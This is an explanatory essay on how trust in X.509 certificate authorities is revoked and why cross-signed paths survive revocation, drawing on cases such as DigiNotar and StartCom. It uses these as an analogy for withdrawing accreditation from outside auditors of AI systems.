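# What X.509 certificate revocation suggests about withdrawing trust in AI auditors

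## Certificates, audits and what it means to withdraw trust

X.509 is the standard format for digital certificates, the signed files a web browser uses to check that a site belongs to the name in the address bar. Certificate authorities (CAs) sign these files. Occasionally a CA makes a serious mistake or suffers a break-in, and the makers of browsers and operating systems have to stop trusting it, which is hard to do completely. Outside auditors of AI systems are in a somewhat similar position. They examine a company or product and sign a statement that other people rely on, often people who could not have done the examination themselves. Some of these auditors will presumably prove unfit for the work too, and the web's experience may help show where an attempt to withdraw trust from them would fail.

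Suppose two national bodies, one British and one American, recognise an assessor (any outside auditor, evaluator or certification body) as competent. The assessor certifies the way a software company manages its AI, and a hospital group buys the company's product partly because of that certificate. The British body then finds that the assessor can no longer do the work properly and withdraws its recognition. The hospital group's purchasing office sees that the American body still recognises the assessor and keeps the certificate on file as valid. Nobody has lied, and perhaps nobody has broken a rule, but the British decision has changed nothing for the hospital group, even though its patients have the most to lose if that decision was right.

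BSI (2026), a British certification company, announced in March 2026 that it held recognition from three bodies for certifying how organisations manage AI: the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in North America and the Raad voor Accreditatie in the Netherlands. BSI has lost none of the three, but if one body withdrew its recognition, a customer could still cite either of the others. That would not necessarily be careless, since the other two bodies might have looked at the same evidence and disagreed. But a buyer who sees only a list of recognised assessors cannot tell whether a body that still recognises BSI has considered the evidence and disagreed or has not yet learned of the withdrawal.

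### Certificates on the web

Public-key cryptography gives each participant a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The owner can use the private key to compute a digital signature over a document. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if a single character of the document has changed. But someone who receives a public key labelled with a bank's name cannot tell whether the bank or a thief holds the matching private key.

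Certificates are meant to close this gap. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the technical standard for certificates on the internet, describes a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject, such as a person or a system. A certificate authority (CA) checks the applicant, puts the name, the key and a period of validity into one file, and signs it with the CA's private key. Software can accept the file even from an untrusted server, because any change to the contents would invalidate the signature.

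To check the CA's signature, the software needs the CA's public key. It may find that key in another certificate, signed by a further CA, but this chain has to end at a key the software already holds. Operating systems and some browsers therefore keep a root store, a list of CA certificates that they trust without further proof. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld, 2020) describes the usual layers. A certificate in the root store is a root certificate. Root CAs mostly issue intermediate certificates, whose holders can issue certificates too. The website's own certificate is the leaf, which cannot be used to issue others. The chain from leaf to root is a trust path. A CA may also obtain a cross-sign, a further certificate for the same name and key from a different issuer, and so have trust paths to two roots at once. The relying party is whoever acts on the result,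 in practice the browser on behalf of the person using it.

*Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an introduction from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes all this as transitive trust. If Alice trusts everything Bob does, and Bob trusts Carol, then Alice can trust Carol without having met her. On the web, Alice usually hasn't heard of Bob either, since few people could name an entry in their browser's root store.

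A certificate authority (CA) may need to revoke a certificate before it expires because the private key has leaked, the subject has changed its name, or the CA issued the certificate in error. To do so, the CA adds the certificate's serial number to a signed list that it publishes at regular intervals. The list entry is the only record that nobody should use the certificate, as APNIC stresses, so a revoked certificate looks the same as a good one to anyone who does not check the list. The list can also be out of date. In one example from Let's Encrypt, a large CA, a list was due to be replaced nine days after it was issued, and a relying party with a stored copy may not learn of a new revocation until then.

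### Audits of AI systems

AI auditing also has layers, made up of organisations and documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the most capable AI systems, defines a developer as a company that trains such models or significantly extends what they can do. A company deploys a system when it makes it available for real economic use, by its own staff or by customers, even if it has never trained a model. Many developers are also deployers, but a hospital group that buys a diagnostic assistant is only a deployer.

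Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a methodical examination, by someone qualified, of what an organisation does and what it says about itself. The audit should give some assurance that the organisation's claims are true or that it meets a standard. They want the report to state its scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them and the conditions under which the conclusions hold. Those conditions matter a good deal for AI because developers keep changing their systems, so a finding that was accurate at the time of the audit may be misleading within weeks.

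ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that applies to inspection and certification in any trade, defines the general terms for this kind of work. An attestation is, strictly, the act of issuing a statement that an object has been shown to meet specified requirements, though people also use the word for the statement itself and for an audit report. The statement conveys assurance but is not, on its own, a contractual or legal guarantee. Certification is attestation by an independent third party about a product, a system or an organisation. Accreditation is attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work, and the body that issues it is an accreditation body. An accreditation body's authority may come from government, from contracts or simply from acceptance by the market.

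AI certification and accreditation have so far developed mainly around the standard ISO/IEC 42001. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, explains that the standard requires an organisation to have policies, defined roles and risk controls for its AI, and that certifiers do not assess individual tools. A certificate therefore does not show that a given model is safe. A companion standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets requirements for certifiers, which accreditation bodies can use as criteria.

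Accreditation bodies in different countries may also agree to accept one another's decisions, an arrangement known as mutual recognition. According to TRECCERT, a company that certifies individual AI professionals, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has brought together the work of two older international bodies under one agreement since January 2026, and ANAB is among the signatories. Mutual recognition means a company does not need a fresh audit in every country where it sells, but a deployer may end up relying on the judgement of a foreign body it knows nothing about.

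The parts of the two systems match up roughly as follows.

| On the web | In AI auditing |
|---|---|
| Root CA | Accreditation body |
| Intermediate CA | Assessor |
| Leaf certificate | Attestation about a developer or a system |
| Cross-sign | Second accreditation of the same assessor |
| Root store | The bodies whose word a deployer accepts |
| Relying party (a browser) | Relying party (a deployer, buyer or insurer) |

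The analogy is weakest in the row for the root store. Few deployers are likely to keep such a definite list of whom they trust, and an assessor may have no accreditation body above it. Relying on such an assessor because of its reputation is more like adding a CA to the root store by hand.

### Four ways to withdraw trust

An auditor "losing its standing" can mean at least four different acts that different parties perform, though people speak of it as a single event.

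An assessor can revoke one attestation and leave its others in force. ISO/IEC call this withdrawal and reserve it to the body that issued the statement, which may act because the client no longer meets the requirements or because the client has asked. A CA does the equivalent when it adds a certificate's serial number to a revocation list. One weakness is that withdrawal depends on the issuer, and an assessor that is disgraced or out of business may be the least likely to review its old files.

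An accreditation body can suspend or withdraw an assessor's accreditation. According to UKAS's *Sanctions*, guidance for the organisations that UKAS accredits, a suspension usually lasts no more than three months, with a maximum of nine. After a withdrawal, the assessor must apply again and go through a full reassessment. In both cases, it must stop providing accredited services and tell its existing and prospective customers. Certificates it has already issued remain unaffected unless it emerges that the assessor issued them incorrectly, in which case the assessor contacts the clients and withdraws them. In X.509, by contrast, software that learns that an intermediate CA's certificate is no longer valid will reject every leaf certificate below it on that path, even those that were issued correctly.

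Under the UKAS rules, the duty to inform does not obviously extend to the hospital group, because the assessor's customer is the software company. UKAS publishes the names of organisations under sanction, and a diligent purchasing office could look there. But confidentiality agreements prevent UKAS from saying publicly why it imposed a sanction, so even a hospital that knew of the sanction would struggle to judge whether its own supplier's certificate was in doubt.

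A developer can end an assessor's contract or cut off its access. For the most capable AI systems, this may be the act that matters most at present. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside evaluations typically ran under custom, confidential contracts, and that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Losing such a contract is weak evidence about the assessor, because it may have been incompetent or too thorough. Its earlier reports stay in circulation either way. The nearest equivalent on the web is a site owner switching to another CA, which is not a finding against the old one.

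Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. They are also voluntary, so a company that hires an auditor can presumably dismiss it.

Lastly, a relying party can stop accepting an issuer altogether, which is distrust in the proper sense. The best-known case on the web is DigiNotar, a CA that attackers compromised in 2011. The keepers of the root stores removed it, and as Hiller and colleagues recount, all the certificates it had issued became untrusted. Nobody had to obtain DigiNotar's consent or work out which certificates were bad. A hospital group, an insurer or a government department could similarly refuse any report from a given assessor. But distrust binds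 only the party that exercises it. A browser maker decides for all its users, whereas a hospital group decides only for itself, and its neighbours may never hear of it.

One of these acts does not automatically bring about the others. In the hypothetical case, the British body withdrew an accreditation, but the assessor revoked nothing and the software company kept its contract. The hospital, the only party whose decision would have protected its patients directly, made no decision.

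### How far the evidence reaches

The comparison between the two systems is an analogy, and a matching table does not show that AI auditing will fail where the web has failed. One reason to doubt the analogy is the role of human judgment. Cooper gives the goal of the certificate system as "deterministic, automated" identification, so the software applies fixed rules and accepts any certificate that passes them. A purchasing officer can question a certificate and call to check it, but can also file it and not look at it again for three years. It is therefore not clear whether human involvement makes AI auditing more or less likely to fail in the same way.

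The evidence is also very uneven. For X.509, Hiller and colleagues studied more than seven years of real traffic, with over 300 billion connections and 225 million certificates, and found 9.3 billion valid trust paths. Researchers can use data like that to count the certificates that stayed valid after a withdrawal.

Accreditation of AI assessors is too new for anything similar. Canada's accreditation body accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 only in 2025, as Sartoretto reports. UKAS gave its first accreditation in the field to BSI. As of September 2026, the joint body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers worldwide, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that someone create an accreditation programme for audits of the most capable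 systems, along with an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Until such a programme exists, nobody can withdraw accreditation of this kind from the assessors of those systems.

UKAS, an established accreditation body, does publish how often it acts against assessors in general. The quarterly totals in its *Sanctions*, a public tally separate from the guidance of the same name, show that it imposed 39 suspensions and 20 withdrawals covering an organisation's entire scope between October 2025 and September 2026. Most fell on laboratories and inspection bodies. Five of the suspensions and two of the withdrawals fell on certification bodies, the type of assessor that issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Since the start of 2020, nine certification bodies have had their accreditation withdrawn outright. The tally covers every field in which UKAS works and has no separate figures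 for AI. Still, it suggests that losing accreditation is uncommon but ordinary, and that AI certifiers are unlikely to avoid it for long.

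## How a certificate chain is checked, and why cross-signing leaves a second path

A browser needs only one valid chain from a website's certificate to a root in the browser's store. To stop trusting a CA, the browser therefore has to reject every chain that runs through it, which is harder when several other CAs have signed certificates for that CA's key.

### Finding a chain

Path building searches for a candidate chain, and path validation checks whether that chain is sound. Cooper's 2008 standard specifies validation in detail but leaves path building to software developers. As a result, two programs can both follow the standard and find different chains for the same website.

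*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure*, by Cooper, Dzambasow and colleagues (2005), gives developers some guidance. (This Cooper is a different person.) In one approach it describes, the software starts at the leaf, reads the issuer's name and collects any CA certificates with that name in the subject field. It picks the most promising one and repeats the step from there until it reaches a certificate that a root has signed. If the chain fails, the software goes back to the last point where it had a choice and tries the next certificate. It can stop at the first chain that passes. Cooper and colleagues want software to be able to find every possible path, since a program cannot use a valid certificate that it cannot connect to a root.

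The candidate certificates come from several places. A website normally sends an intermediate certificate along with its own, the leaf, which usually also contains an address where software can download its issuer's certificate. According to the security writer Scott Helme, Firefox also gradually downloads a list of known intermediates in advance, which had 2,727 entries when he wrote. Other programs search less thoroughly. When the root certificate AddTrust External CA Root expired on 30 May 2020, some older software stopped after trying one expired chain, according to the security company Sophos (2020), although a second attempt with fresher certificates would have succeeded.

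### Checking a chain

Validation starts at the root and works down to the leaf. The software begins with the name and public key of one root, which it trusts because they came with the browser or operating system. It treats these as the current issuer and takes the certificates in order. For each certificate, Cooper requires the following:

1. The issuer name in the certificate matches the name of the current issuer.
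2. The signature verifies with the current issuer's public key.
3. Today's date falls within the certificate's period of validity.
4. If another certificate follows in the chain, this one has a field marking its holder as a CA.
5. The number of intermediates does not exceed any limit in a certificate higher up the chain.
6. The names in the certificate fall within any name constraints from higher up the chain.
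7. The issuer has not revoked the certificate.

The software then uses the subject name and public key from that certificate to check the next one. A single failure ends the attempt. Cooper puts the revocation check alongside the date check, but the order does not affect the result, because a chain has to pass every check.

Without the field that marks a CA, anyone with an ordinary website certificate could sign certificates for other people's sites. Chromium, the open-source project on which Google's Chrome browser is based, publishes a list of certificates and keys that it blocks. The list includes two certificates that the CA TurkTrust issued with this field set wrongly, which allowed their holders to issue further certificates.

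To check for revocation, software looks up a certificate by its issuer's name and serial number. Cooper's procedure assumes that the certificate is good until a list shows otherwise. Each entry on the list applies to only one certificate. If a different issuer has also signed a certificate for the same CA, that certificate has a different issuer name and its own serial number, so the entry does not match it.

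### Why another certificate will do

A leaf certificate contains its issuer's name and a signature made with the issuer's private key. The checks do not tie it to any particular certificate that the issuer holds. Helme explains that a certificate is issued from a key, although people in the industry often talk as if an intermediate certificate did the issuing. Hiller and colleagues point out that software can therefore use any CA certificate with the right subject name and public key, because the name will match and the signature will verify.

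Helme's example is Let's Encrypt, which then had two certificates for an intermediate called Let's Encrypt Authority X3. One came from Let's Encrypt's own root, ISRG Root X1, and the other from DST Root CA X3, which belonged to an older CA called IdenTrust. The two had different issuers and serial numbers but the same subject and public key. A website could send its visitors either one.

Helme then tested what happens when a browser stops trusting one of the two roots. With DST Root CA X3 marked as untrusted in Windows and Firefox, Helme set up a test site that sent only its leaf certificate. Chrome and Firefox both refused to connect. When the site also sent the intermediate that ISRG Root X1 had signed, both browsers connected. Helme then switched the site back to sending only the leaf, and Firefox still connected. Helme guessed that Firefox had stored the second intermediate during the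 previous visit. The site's configuration and the trust settings were the same in the first and last trials, but Firefox connected only in the last. Someone checking whether removing trust in a root has worked might therefore see the browser refuse a site that it will accept the next day.

### What cross-signing is for

CAs have good reasons to cross-sign, and the most obvious is that a new root can take years to get into the root stores. Let's Encrypt opened in 2015 and, according to Hiller and colleagues, relied on IdenTrust's cross-signs for more than five years. Without them, it would have had to wait for root stores to add its own root and for users to receive the update. Similarly, Starfield, an established CA, cross-signed Amazon's new root immediately in 2015. Mozilla and Google did not add that root to their stores until 2017, and Apple did not until 2018.

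Cross-signing also helps people with old devices. A phone that no longer gets updates may never receive a new root, but it can still reach a website through a chain that ends at an older one. The same method works when CAs change their cryptography. In 2012, for example, GlobalSign issued an intermediate for Virginia Tech with a signature based on SHA-1, an algorithm the industry was preparing to abandon. It signed the same name and key again in December 2014 using the stronger SHA-256, and the older certificate remained available until its revocation in January 2017. During those two years, both old and new software could find a chain they could verify.

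Hiller and colleagues found 322 sets of root or intermediate certificates in which different issuers had signed for the same name and key. They judged that 57 of these sets helped a new CA get started, 64 extended trust to further root stores, and 46 made trust last longer in stores that already had a path. The remaining 155, nearly half, only added alternative paths to root stores that the CA could already reach. These spare paths can prevent disruption. When Mozilla and Google removed a root belonging to the CA ValiCert because its key was too short to be safe, intermediates for three companies that depended on it stayed valid through a cross-sign from another CA, SECOM. Nobody had accused the three companies of anything, so this was presumably the right outcome. But validation software cannot distinguish this case from one in which the intermediate itself is the problem.

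Cross-signing has drawbacks even when every CA behaves well. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues worried about unintended paths, since transitive trust can lead people to accept a CA that the one they chose has never examined. They also worried that a CA with strict procedures might cross-sign one with looser procedures, so that people who chose the strict CA would end up relying on the looser one.

### Limits on a cross-signed CA

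A CA can reduce these risks by putting limits in the certificate it signs. One is a path-length constraint, which caps how many intermediates may follow in the chain. With a limit of zero, the recipient can issue leaf certificates but cannot usefully create or cross-sign other CAs on that path.

A name constraint limits the names for which the recipient may issue certificates. It can list permitted names, excluded names or both. A constraint that permits example.com, for instance, also covers www.example.com but not example.net. Under Cooper's rules, the software accepts only names that every constraint so far has permitted, and rejects any name that one of them has excluded. A CA lower in the chain can therefore tighten these limits but not loosen them. Two of IdenTrust's early cross-signs for Let's Encrypt excluded names ending in .mil, the domain of the US military.

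These limits apply to a particular certificate rather than to the CA's key. If another issuer signs an unrestricted certificate for the same CA, software can use that one and bypass the limits.

Name constraints also depend on software that enforces them. X.509 certificates have a "critical" flag for extra fields. Software must reject a certificate if it cannot process a field marked critical, but it may ignore an unfamiliar field without the flag. Cooper requires CAs to mark name constraints as critical. Hiller and colleagues found that the CA QuoVadis did not do so when it cross-signed a Swiss government CA in 2017. QuoVadis had listed the domains that the government could use, but a program that did not understand name constraints could have accepted a Swiss government certificate for any website.

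This seems to have caused no harm. All 1,039 certificates that Hiller and colleagues observed from this CA were for domains on the list. An earlier cross-sign for another Swiss government CA had no name constraints, and nine of the 756 certificates that depended on it were for domains off the list, though still Swiss. The Swiss government did not abuse its position, but some software would not have prevented it from doing so.

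It is unclear why QuoVadis left out the flag, possibly because older software rejects every certificate below a critical constraint, including those that respect the limit. A CA that wants to serve old devices therefore has a motive to make the constraint optional, but this removes the protection on those devices.

A relying party can avoid this problem by imposing a limit itself. After an organisation under the Indian government's CA issued improper certificates, Chromium blocked that organisation and restricted the parent CA to part of India's domain. Such a limit works whatever flags the certificates contain, but it protects only people whose browsers have the rule.

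### Trust as a graph

Drawing the certificates as a graph makes it easier to see what a withdrawal has to achieve. Each node is a CA or website, identified by its name and public key together, and each certificate is an arrow from the issuer's node to the subject's. ZCrypto's *graph.go* (2017), part of a University of Michigan toolset for studying certificates, uses this model. A leaf is acceptable if at least one valid path of arrows leads to it from a root.

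Suppose a root store contains two roots, Alder and Birch. A CA named Cedar is not in the root store but holds three certificates. Certificate 1 is from Alder. Certificates 2 and 3 are both from Birch, which signed a second time when it changed algorithms. (ZCrypto allows for this, since one node can have several arrows to another.) Cedar has issued a leaf certificate to a website. If the software can find all of these certificates and checks for revocation, the possible paths are as follows.

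| Action | Paths left to the website |
|---|---|
| None | Alder → Cedar by certificate 1; Birch → Cedar by certificate 2; Birch → Cedar by certificate 3 |
| Alder revokes certificate 1 | Birch → Cedar by certificate 2; Birch → Cedar by certificate 3 |
| Alder revokes 1 and Birch revokes 2 | Birch → Cedar by certificate 3 |
| The root store removes Birch | Alder → Cedar by certificate 1 |
| The software blocks Cedar's key | None |

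Alder has done all it can by revoking certificate 1, but visitors to the website will notice no difference. Birch could revoke certificate 2 in good faith, forget certificate 3, and also achieve nothing. Removing Birch from the root store would eliminate two paths, but it would also harm every other CA that depends on Birch and leave the path through Alder in place.

The number of paths grows quickly with more levels of CAs. If Cedar signs two certificates for a lower CA, each website below that CA has three times two, or six, paths to a root. With four levels of CAs and three certificates for the CA at each level, there are 3⁴ = 81 paths but only 12 CA certificates. Cooper and colleagues drew a network of six CAs with 22 certificates between them and counted 5,092,429 possible paths from one CA to a leaf below another. On the web, Hiller and colleagues found one intermediate with 45,225,135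 valid paths. The AddTrust root that expired in 2020 had 3.7 billion paths to about six million certificates, an average of roughly 620 each.

Revoking the three certificates issued to Cedar blocks every path through it, however many there are, because each path has to enter Cedar's node by one of the arrows pointing at it. But this works only if somebody knows about all three. Hiller and colleagues note that nobody keeps systematic track of cross-signs, and a single forgotten certificate can keep the certificates of every website below Cedar valid.

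Each issuer also has to revoke its certificate in time. Suppose, for illustration, that five issuers have each signed one certificate for a CA and that each has a 90% chance of revoking it in time. If they act independently, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance that at least one path survives. For the chance that all five succeed to reach 90%, each issuer would need to succeed about 98% of the time.

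Independence is a questionable assumption, because all five issuers would probably hear about a scandal at the same time. The chance of complete revocation would be 0.9 if they always succeeded or failed together, and 0.5 if no two of them ever failed on the same occasion. An extra issuer does not make the CA easier to isolate in any of these cases.

The same reasoning applies to auditors wherever a buyer requires recognition from only one body. In the hospital group's case, the British body could withdraw its own recognition of the assessor but not the American body's.

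Organisations need fewer certificates if they use what Cooper and colleagues call a bridge, a central CA that exchanges certificates with each of them. Ten organisations that cross-sign one another directly need 45 pairs of certificates, but with a bridge they need ten. The bridge can also cut a participant off from all the others by revoking one certificate, provided that no one else has cross-signed that participant directly, but everyone has to rely on the bridge to act.

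### Revoking a certificate and distrusting a key

Revoking a certificate removes one arrow from the graph, while blocking a key removes the node and every arrow into or out of it. The block still applies if other CAs have signed certificates for that key, or sign new ones later.

Chrome can block either a single certificate or a public key. Chromium's *crl_set.h* (2012), which defines the browser's built-in revocation list, has one check for a certificate's serial number together with its issuer's key, and another for blocked keys, which the browser rejects wherever they appear in a chain. When Chromium acted against the compromised CA DigiNotar, it blocked the public keys as well as the certificates.

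Removing a CA from a root store is weaker than blocking its key, although people call both "distrust". Removal only stops a path from starting at that CA. If another root has cross-signed the CA, software can still reach it as an intermediate, and the certificates it issued remain valid. Mozilla engineers considered this sort of problem when they discussed adding DigiNotar to OneCRL, Firefox's list of revoked CA certificates. One engineer thought listing the roots should be enough but recommended listing the intermediates too, including one that another CA had cross-signed.

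Blocking a key invalidates every certificate that the CA has issued, including those of websites that did nothing wrong and may need days or weeks to find a replacement. A block in Chrome also doesn't protect a payment terminal that uses different software, whereas a revocation by Alder applies to everyone who checks Alder's list.

Blocking a key also doesn't block the organisation that holds it. A distrusted CA can generate a new key and ask another CA to sign it. Chromium partly addresses this with a rule that accepts a given CA name only with keys from an approved list. But if the CA changes its name as well as its key, the software will treat it as a new CA.

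## Cases in which distrusted certificate authorities stayed valid

Browsers began to distrust StartCom in 2016. In 2017 it set up new keys and had another CA sign them, a practice called cross-signing. Hiller and colleagues found this case and others like it in years of recorded traffic, in what they describe as the first systematic study of cross-signing.

### How Hiller and colleagues counted

The traffic came from several universities and research networks, mostly in North America, which recorded the certificates that servers sent between February 2012 and August 2019. Hiller and colleagues added CA certificates from public logs to cover CAs that users of those networks had not come across. About 23.5 million of the 225 million certificates in the collection were valid. The researchers tried to build every path from each certificate to a root, and checked the paths against successive versions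 of the root stores and the revocation lists of browser makers and CAs.

Certificates counted as cross-signs only if their validity periods overlapped by at least 121 days, a threshold meant to exclude ordinary renewals. Of the 322 groups of CA certificates that met this test, 86 included a root and 236 contained only intermediates. In 16 groups, a certificate stayed valid after a revocation.

Hiller and colleagues found the 16 by searching the traffic data by hand, without the public logs. That is 5% of the 322 groups, but the share of attempted revocations that failed is probably higher, because many of the groups presumably never had a certificate revoked. In most of the cases that the researchers describe, a CA had stopped using a certificate or replaced it. Only the StartCom and DigiNotar cases involved a decision by browser makers that the CA itself was unfit.

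### StartCom and Certinomis

StartCom's trouble began with its owner, WoSign, which had not disclosed its purchase of StartCom in time and had backdated certificates to get around a ban on new SHA-1 signatures. Mozilla responded by having Firefox reject any certificate issued after 21 October 2016 that chained to a WoSign or StartCom root. Firefox continued to accept older certificates for the time being. Google took similar action, and Mozilla removed the roots in January 2018.

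Several other CAs had cross-signed WoSign. Comodo and Unizeto revoked their cross-signs in 2016. Certplus never revoked the three it had issued. Hiller and colleagues conclude that these did no harm only because Microsoft restricted the Certplus root in 2017 and disabled it in 2018.

Mozilla's rule applied only to paths that ended at particular roots. In April 2017 Certinomis, a French CA that Firefox trusted, signed certificates for two new StartCom intermediates. Paths through these certificates ended at Certinomis's root, so the rule did not cover them. Certinomis entered the two certificates in the browser makers' shared database on 2 August, 111 days after the date on them. Rudenberg (2017) reported them the same day on Mozilla's public mailing list, in *StartCom cross-signs disclosed by Certinomis*. He linked to 46 certificates that the StartCom intermediates had issued in breach of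 industry rules, and asked Mozilla to block both intermediates.

Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla at first thought the cross-signing itself was acceptable, because new CAs commonly obtain a cross-sign while Mozilla reviews their roots, and these were new StartCom certificates, not the old ones that Mozilla had restricted. In Rudenberg's thread, Ryan Sleevi, a developer at Google, replied that StartCom was not a new CA. He argued that Mozilla's conditions for StartCom's return would mean little if a removed CA could avoid them by paying for a cross-sign. Wilson replied, "Clearly I hadn't thought of it this way," and came to support blocking the intermediates. She also found that Mozilla's conditions did not explicitly forbid cross-signing StartCom's new roots.

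An accreditation body would face the same question if it withdrew recognition from an AI auditor whose staff then set up a new company. Unless the body had said whether its decision applied to the staff or only to the old company, another body could recognise the new company in good faith.

Accounts differ on how long the StartCom path stayed open. Hiller and colleagues put it at about six months, starting in April. Wilson's *Certinomis*, the report that Mozilla opened on the case, includes a reply from Franck Leroy, the CA's technical director. He said that Certinomis held the certificates back until StartCom had passed an audit, and that StartCom therefore could not have used the path before August. Mozilla added both intermediates to OneCRL in September, and Certinomis planned its own revocation for 18 October. If Leroy was right, the path was open to Firefox users for less than two months.

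One participant in the mailing-list discussion objected that a CA does not have to "use" a path, because browsers may find it on their own. Helme's experiment with stored intermediates suggests that this is true once a certificate is in circulation. But a browser cannot build a path from a certificate that the issuer has never released, so the shorter estimate is probably closer to the real exposure.

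Hiller and colleagues found just 11 certificates that the cross-sign made valid, and saw some of them in a small number of connections. Certinomis maintained that StartCom had issued only test certificates. Seeing a certificate in the traffic also does not show that any browser accepted it by way of Certinomis, since the browser would have needed a copy of the cross-sign.

When Mozilla assessed StartCom's attempted return, it said that Certinomis's cross-sign might have met the letter of its requirements but thought it went against their spirit. Two years later, Mozilla's *CA/Certinomis Issues* listed the cross-sign first among its complaints. The CA's chief executive, François Chassery, replied that Certinomis had broken no existing rule and had asked Mozilla in advance whether the plan was acceptable. Mozilla answered that Certinomis had carried out a different plan from the one it proposed.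 Mozilla then removed Certinomis from Firefox, as Hanno Böck reported in *Certificate authority Certinomis removed from Firefox browser*. The cross-sign was only part of the reason, because the list also included gaps in audits and 13 reports of faulty certificates.

### DigiNotar

The attacker who broke into DigiNotar in 2011 obtained certificates for several domains, including Google's and the site where Firefox users download add-ons. DigiNotar's certificates had a second path to a trusted root, because Entrust, an established CA, had cross-signed DigiNotar's root in 2007 with a certificate valid until August 2013.

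Microsoft and Google blocked both the DigiNotar root and the cross-sign, and Mozilla built a block into its own software. These blocks protected people using an up-to-date browser.

Other programs often copy a browser maker's list of roots without its special blocks. Removing DigiNotar from the list made little difference to these programs, because Entrust had cross-signed DigiNotar and Entrust's root was still on the list. That root stayed in Mozilla's and Google's stores until 2015 and in Microsoft's and Apple's for longer. Such a program could have accepted a DigiNotar certificate until the cross-sign expired, up to two years after the browsers rejected the CA.

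Hiller and colleagues do not report how many connections this affected, and their recordings began in February 2012, months after the break-in. DigiNotar is therefore weaker evidence than StartCom of how often people relied on a leftover path, but it is probably the more serious case. StartCom's certificates were mostly botched tests, whereas an attacker had obtained DigiNotar certificates for some of the most visited sites in the world. One such certificate can let an attacker impersonate a site, so seeing few affected connections in ordinary traffic is only limited reassurance. The recordings were also made mainly at North American universities, so they would probably miss an attack on people elsewhere.

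### Revocations that missed a certificate

In other cases, nobody had accused the CA of wrongdoing. Actalis, an Italian CA, had an intermediate with two certificates, one from its own root and a cross-sign from Baltimore CyberTrust Root. The issuers revoked both in November 2016 because Actalis had stopped using the intermediate. Mozilla added both to its list, but Google added only the one from Actalis. The cross-sign kept working on Android phones and other devices that used Google's root store until it expired two years later. This affected 13 certificates in the recorded traffic.

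Hiller and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere:

| CA certificate | What went wrong | Certificates affected |
|---|---|---|
| Actalis Authentication CA G2 | Google's list omitted the cross-sign | 13 |
| GlobalSign Extended Validation CA - SHA256 - G2 | GlobalSign revoked one certificate and left the other | No unexpired ones found |
| Entrust Certification Authority - L1E | Entrust revoked the cross-sign seven months after the rest | None still valid |
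| DoD Interoperability Root CA 2 (US defence department) | An issuer revoked one certificate but the cross-signs stayed | 10 |
| NASA Operational CA | The same | 5,725 |
| DHS CA4 (US homeland security department) | The same | 4 |

The NASA case accounts for almost all the certificates in the table. Adding StartCom's 11 brings the total to 5,763, or about one in 4,000 valid certificates in the collection. The three American agencies had only replaced old certificates, so there is little reason to think anyone was in danger.

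These cases matter more for what they suggest about record-keeping. GlobalSign and Entrust had each issued the certificates themselves and needed no other company's cooperation, yet in each case one certificate stayed valid when its counterpart did not. GlobalSign gave no explanation, so the omission may have been deliberate, although Hiller and colleagues believe it should have revoked both. An accreditation body that withdraws recognition from an AI auditor usually has less information, because it did not issue other bodies' recognition of the auditor and may not know that it exists.

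### The US Federal PKI

A cross-sign can also extend trust to CAs that a root store has never accepted. The Federal PKI, the system of CAs that serves the US government, applied to join Mozilla's root store in 2009, but the application failed in 2018. Participants in the public discussion had questioned whether its certificates met Mozilla's requirements.

In 2015, while the application was pending, IdenTrust and VeriSign both cross-signed the Federal Bridge CA 2013, a bridge of the kind Cooper and colleagues describe. Because the government's CAs had cross-signed one another extensively, the two signatures made a large part of the Federal PKI acceptable to software that used Mozilla's root store. An outsider who signs for a bridge may therefore be vouching for everyone connected to it.

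VeriSign's cross-sign expired in July 2016. IdenTrust revoked its cross-sign in February 2016, but Mozilla did not add it to OneCRL until November 2017, 21 months later. Hiller and colleagues report no misuse during this period, but they are concerned that governments can put political pressure on the CAs they run. That is one reason for a root store to examine such a CA before trusting it.

### Forgotten paths and intended ones

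By far the largest leftover path that Hiller and colleagues describe appears to have been deliberate. In 2017, Mozilla and Google removed the root UTN-USERFirst-Hardware from their stores because its owner, Comodo, no longer used it as a root. Comodo left a cross-sign for the same key in place, and 4,244,104 leaf certificates, about 18% of all the valid ones in the collection, still had valid paths that depended on it. Revoking the cross-sign just to clean up could have caused widespread disruption.

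Comodo had handled another root differently. Mozilla and Google removed UTN-DATACorp SGC in 2015, but its cross-signs stayed valid, and Comodo asked for their revocation about three months later. Until then, an outsider would have seen much the same thing as with UTN-USERFirst-Hardware, a root that was gone from the stores while its cross-signs still worked. Hiller and colleagues concluded, "from everything we can tell", that Comodo meant to keep the larger path, and the public record allowed about that much certainty. The hospital group would be in a similar position if it saw that one body had dropped an AI auditor and another had not.

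Company sales make it even harder to know what anyone intended. Comodo's CAs cross-signed Network Solutions' root in 2006 and 2010. Network Solutions changed owners at least twice after the first cross-sign, and the cross-signs remained valid until 2020. Entrust cross-signed a DigiCert root in 2006, and the new owners who bought Entrust in 2009 and 2013 each became responsible for a path to another company's certificates. DigiCert took on cross-signs for Wells Fargo and for the Swiss, Belgian and Portuguese governments when it bought Verizon's certificate business in 2015. Hiller and colleagues, again counting by hand, found 35 groups affected by a change of ownership, but could not tell whether the buyers had decided to keep the cross-signs or did not know about them.

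CAs still have good reasons to create second paths. When Mozilla was about to remove roots, it advised websites with visitors on old software to serve cross-signed chains that both old and new programs would accept (*Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes*).

### What has changed since the study

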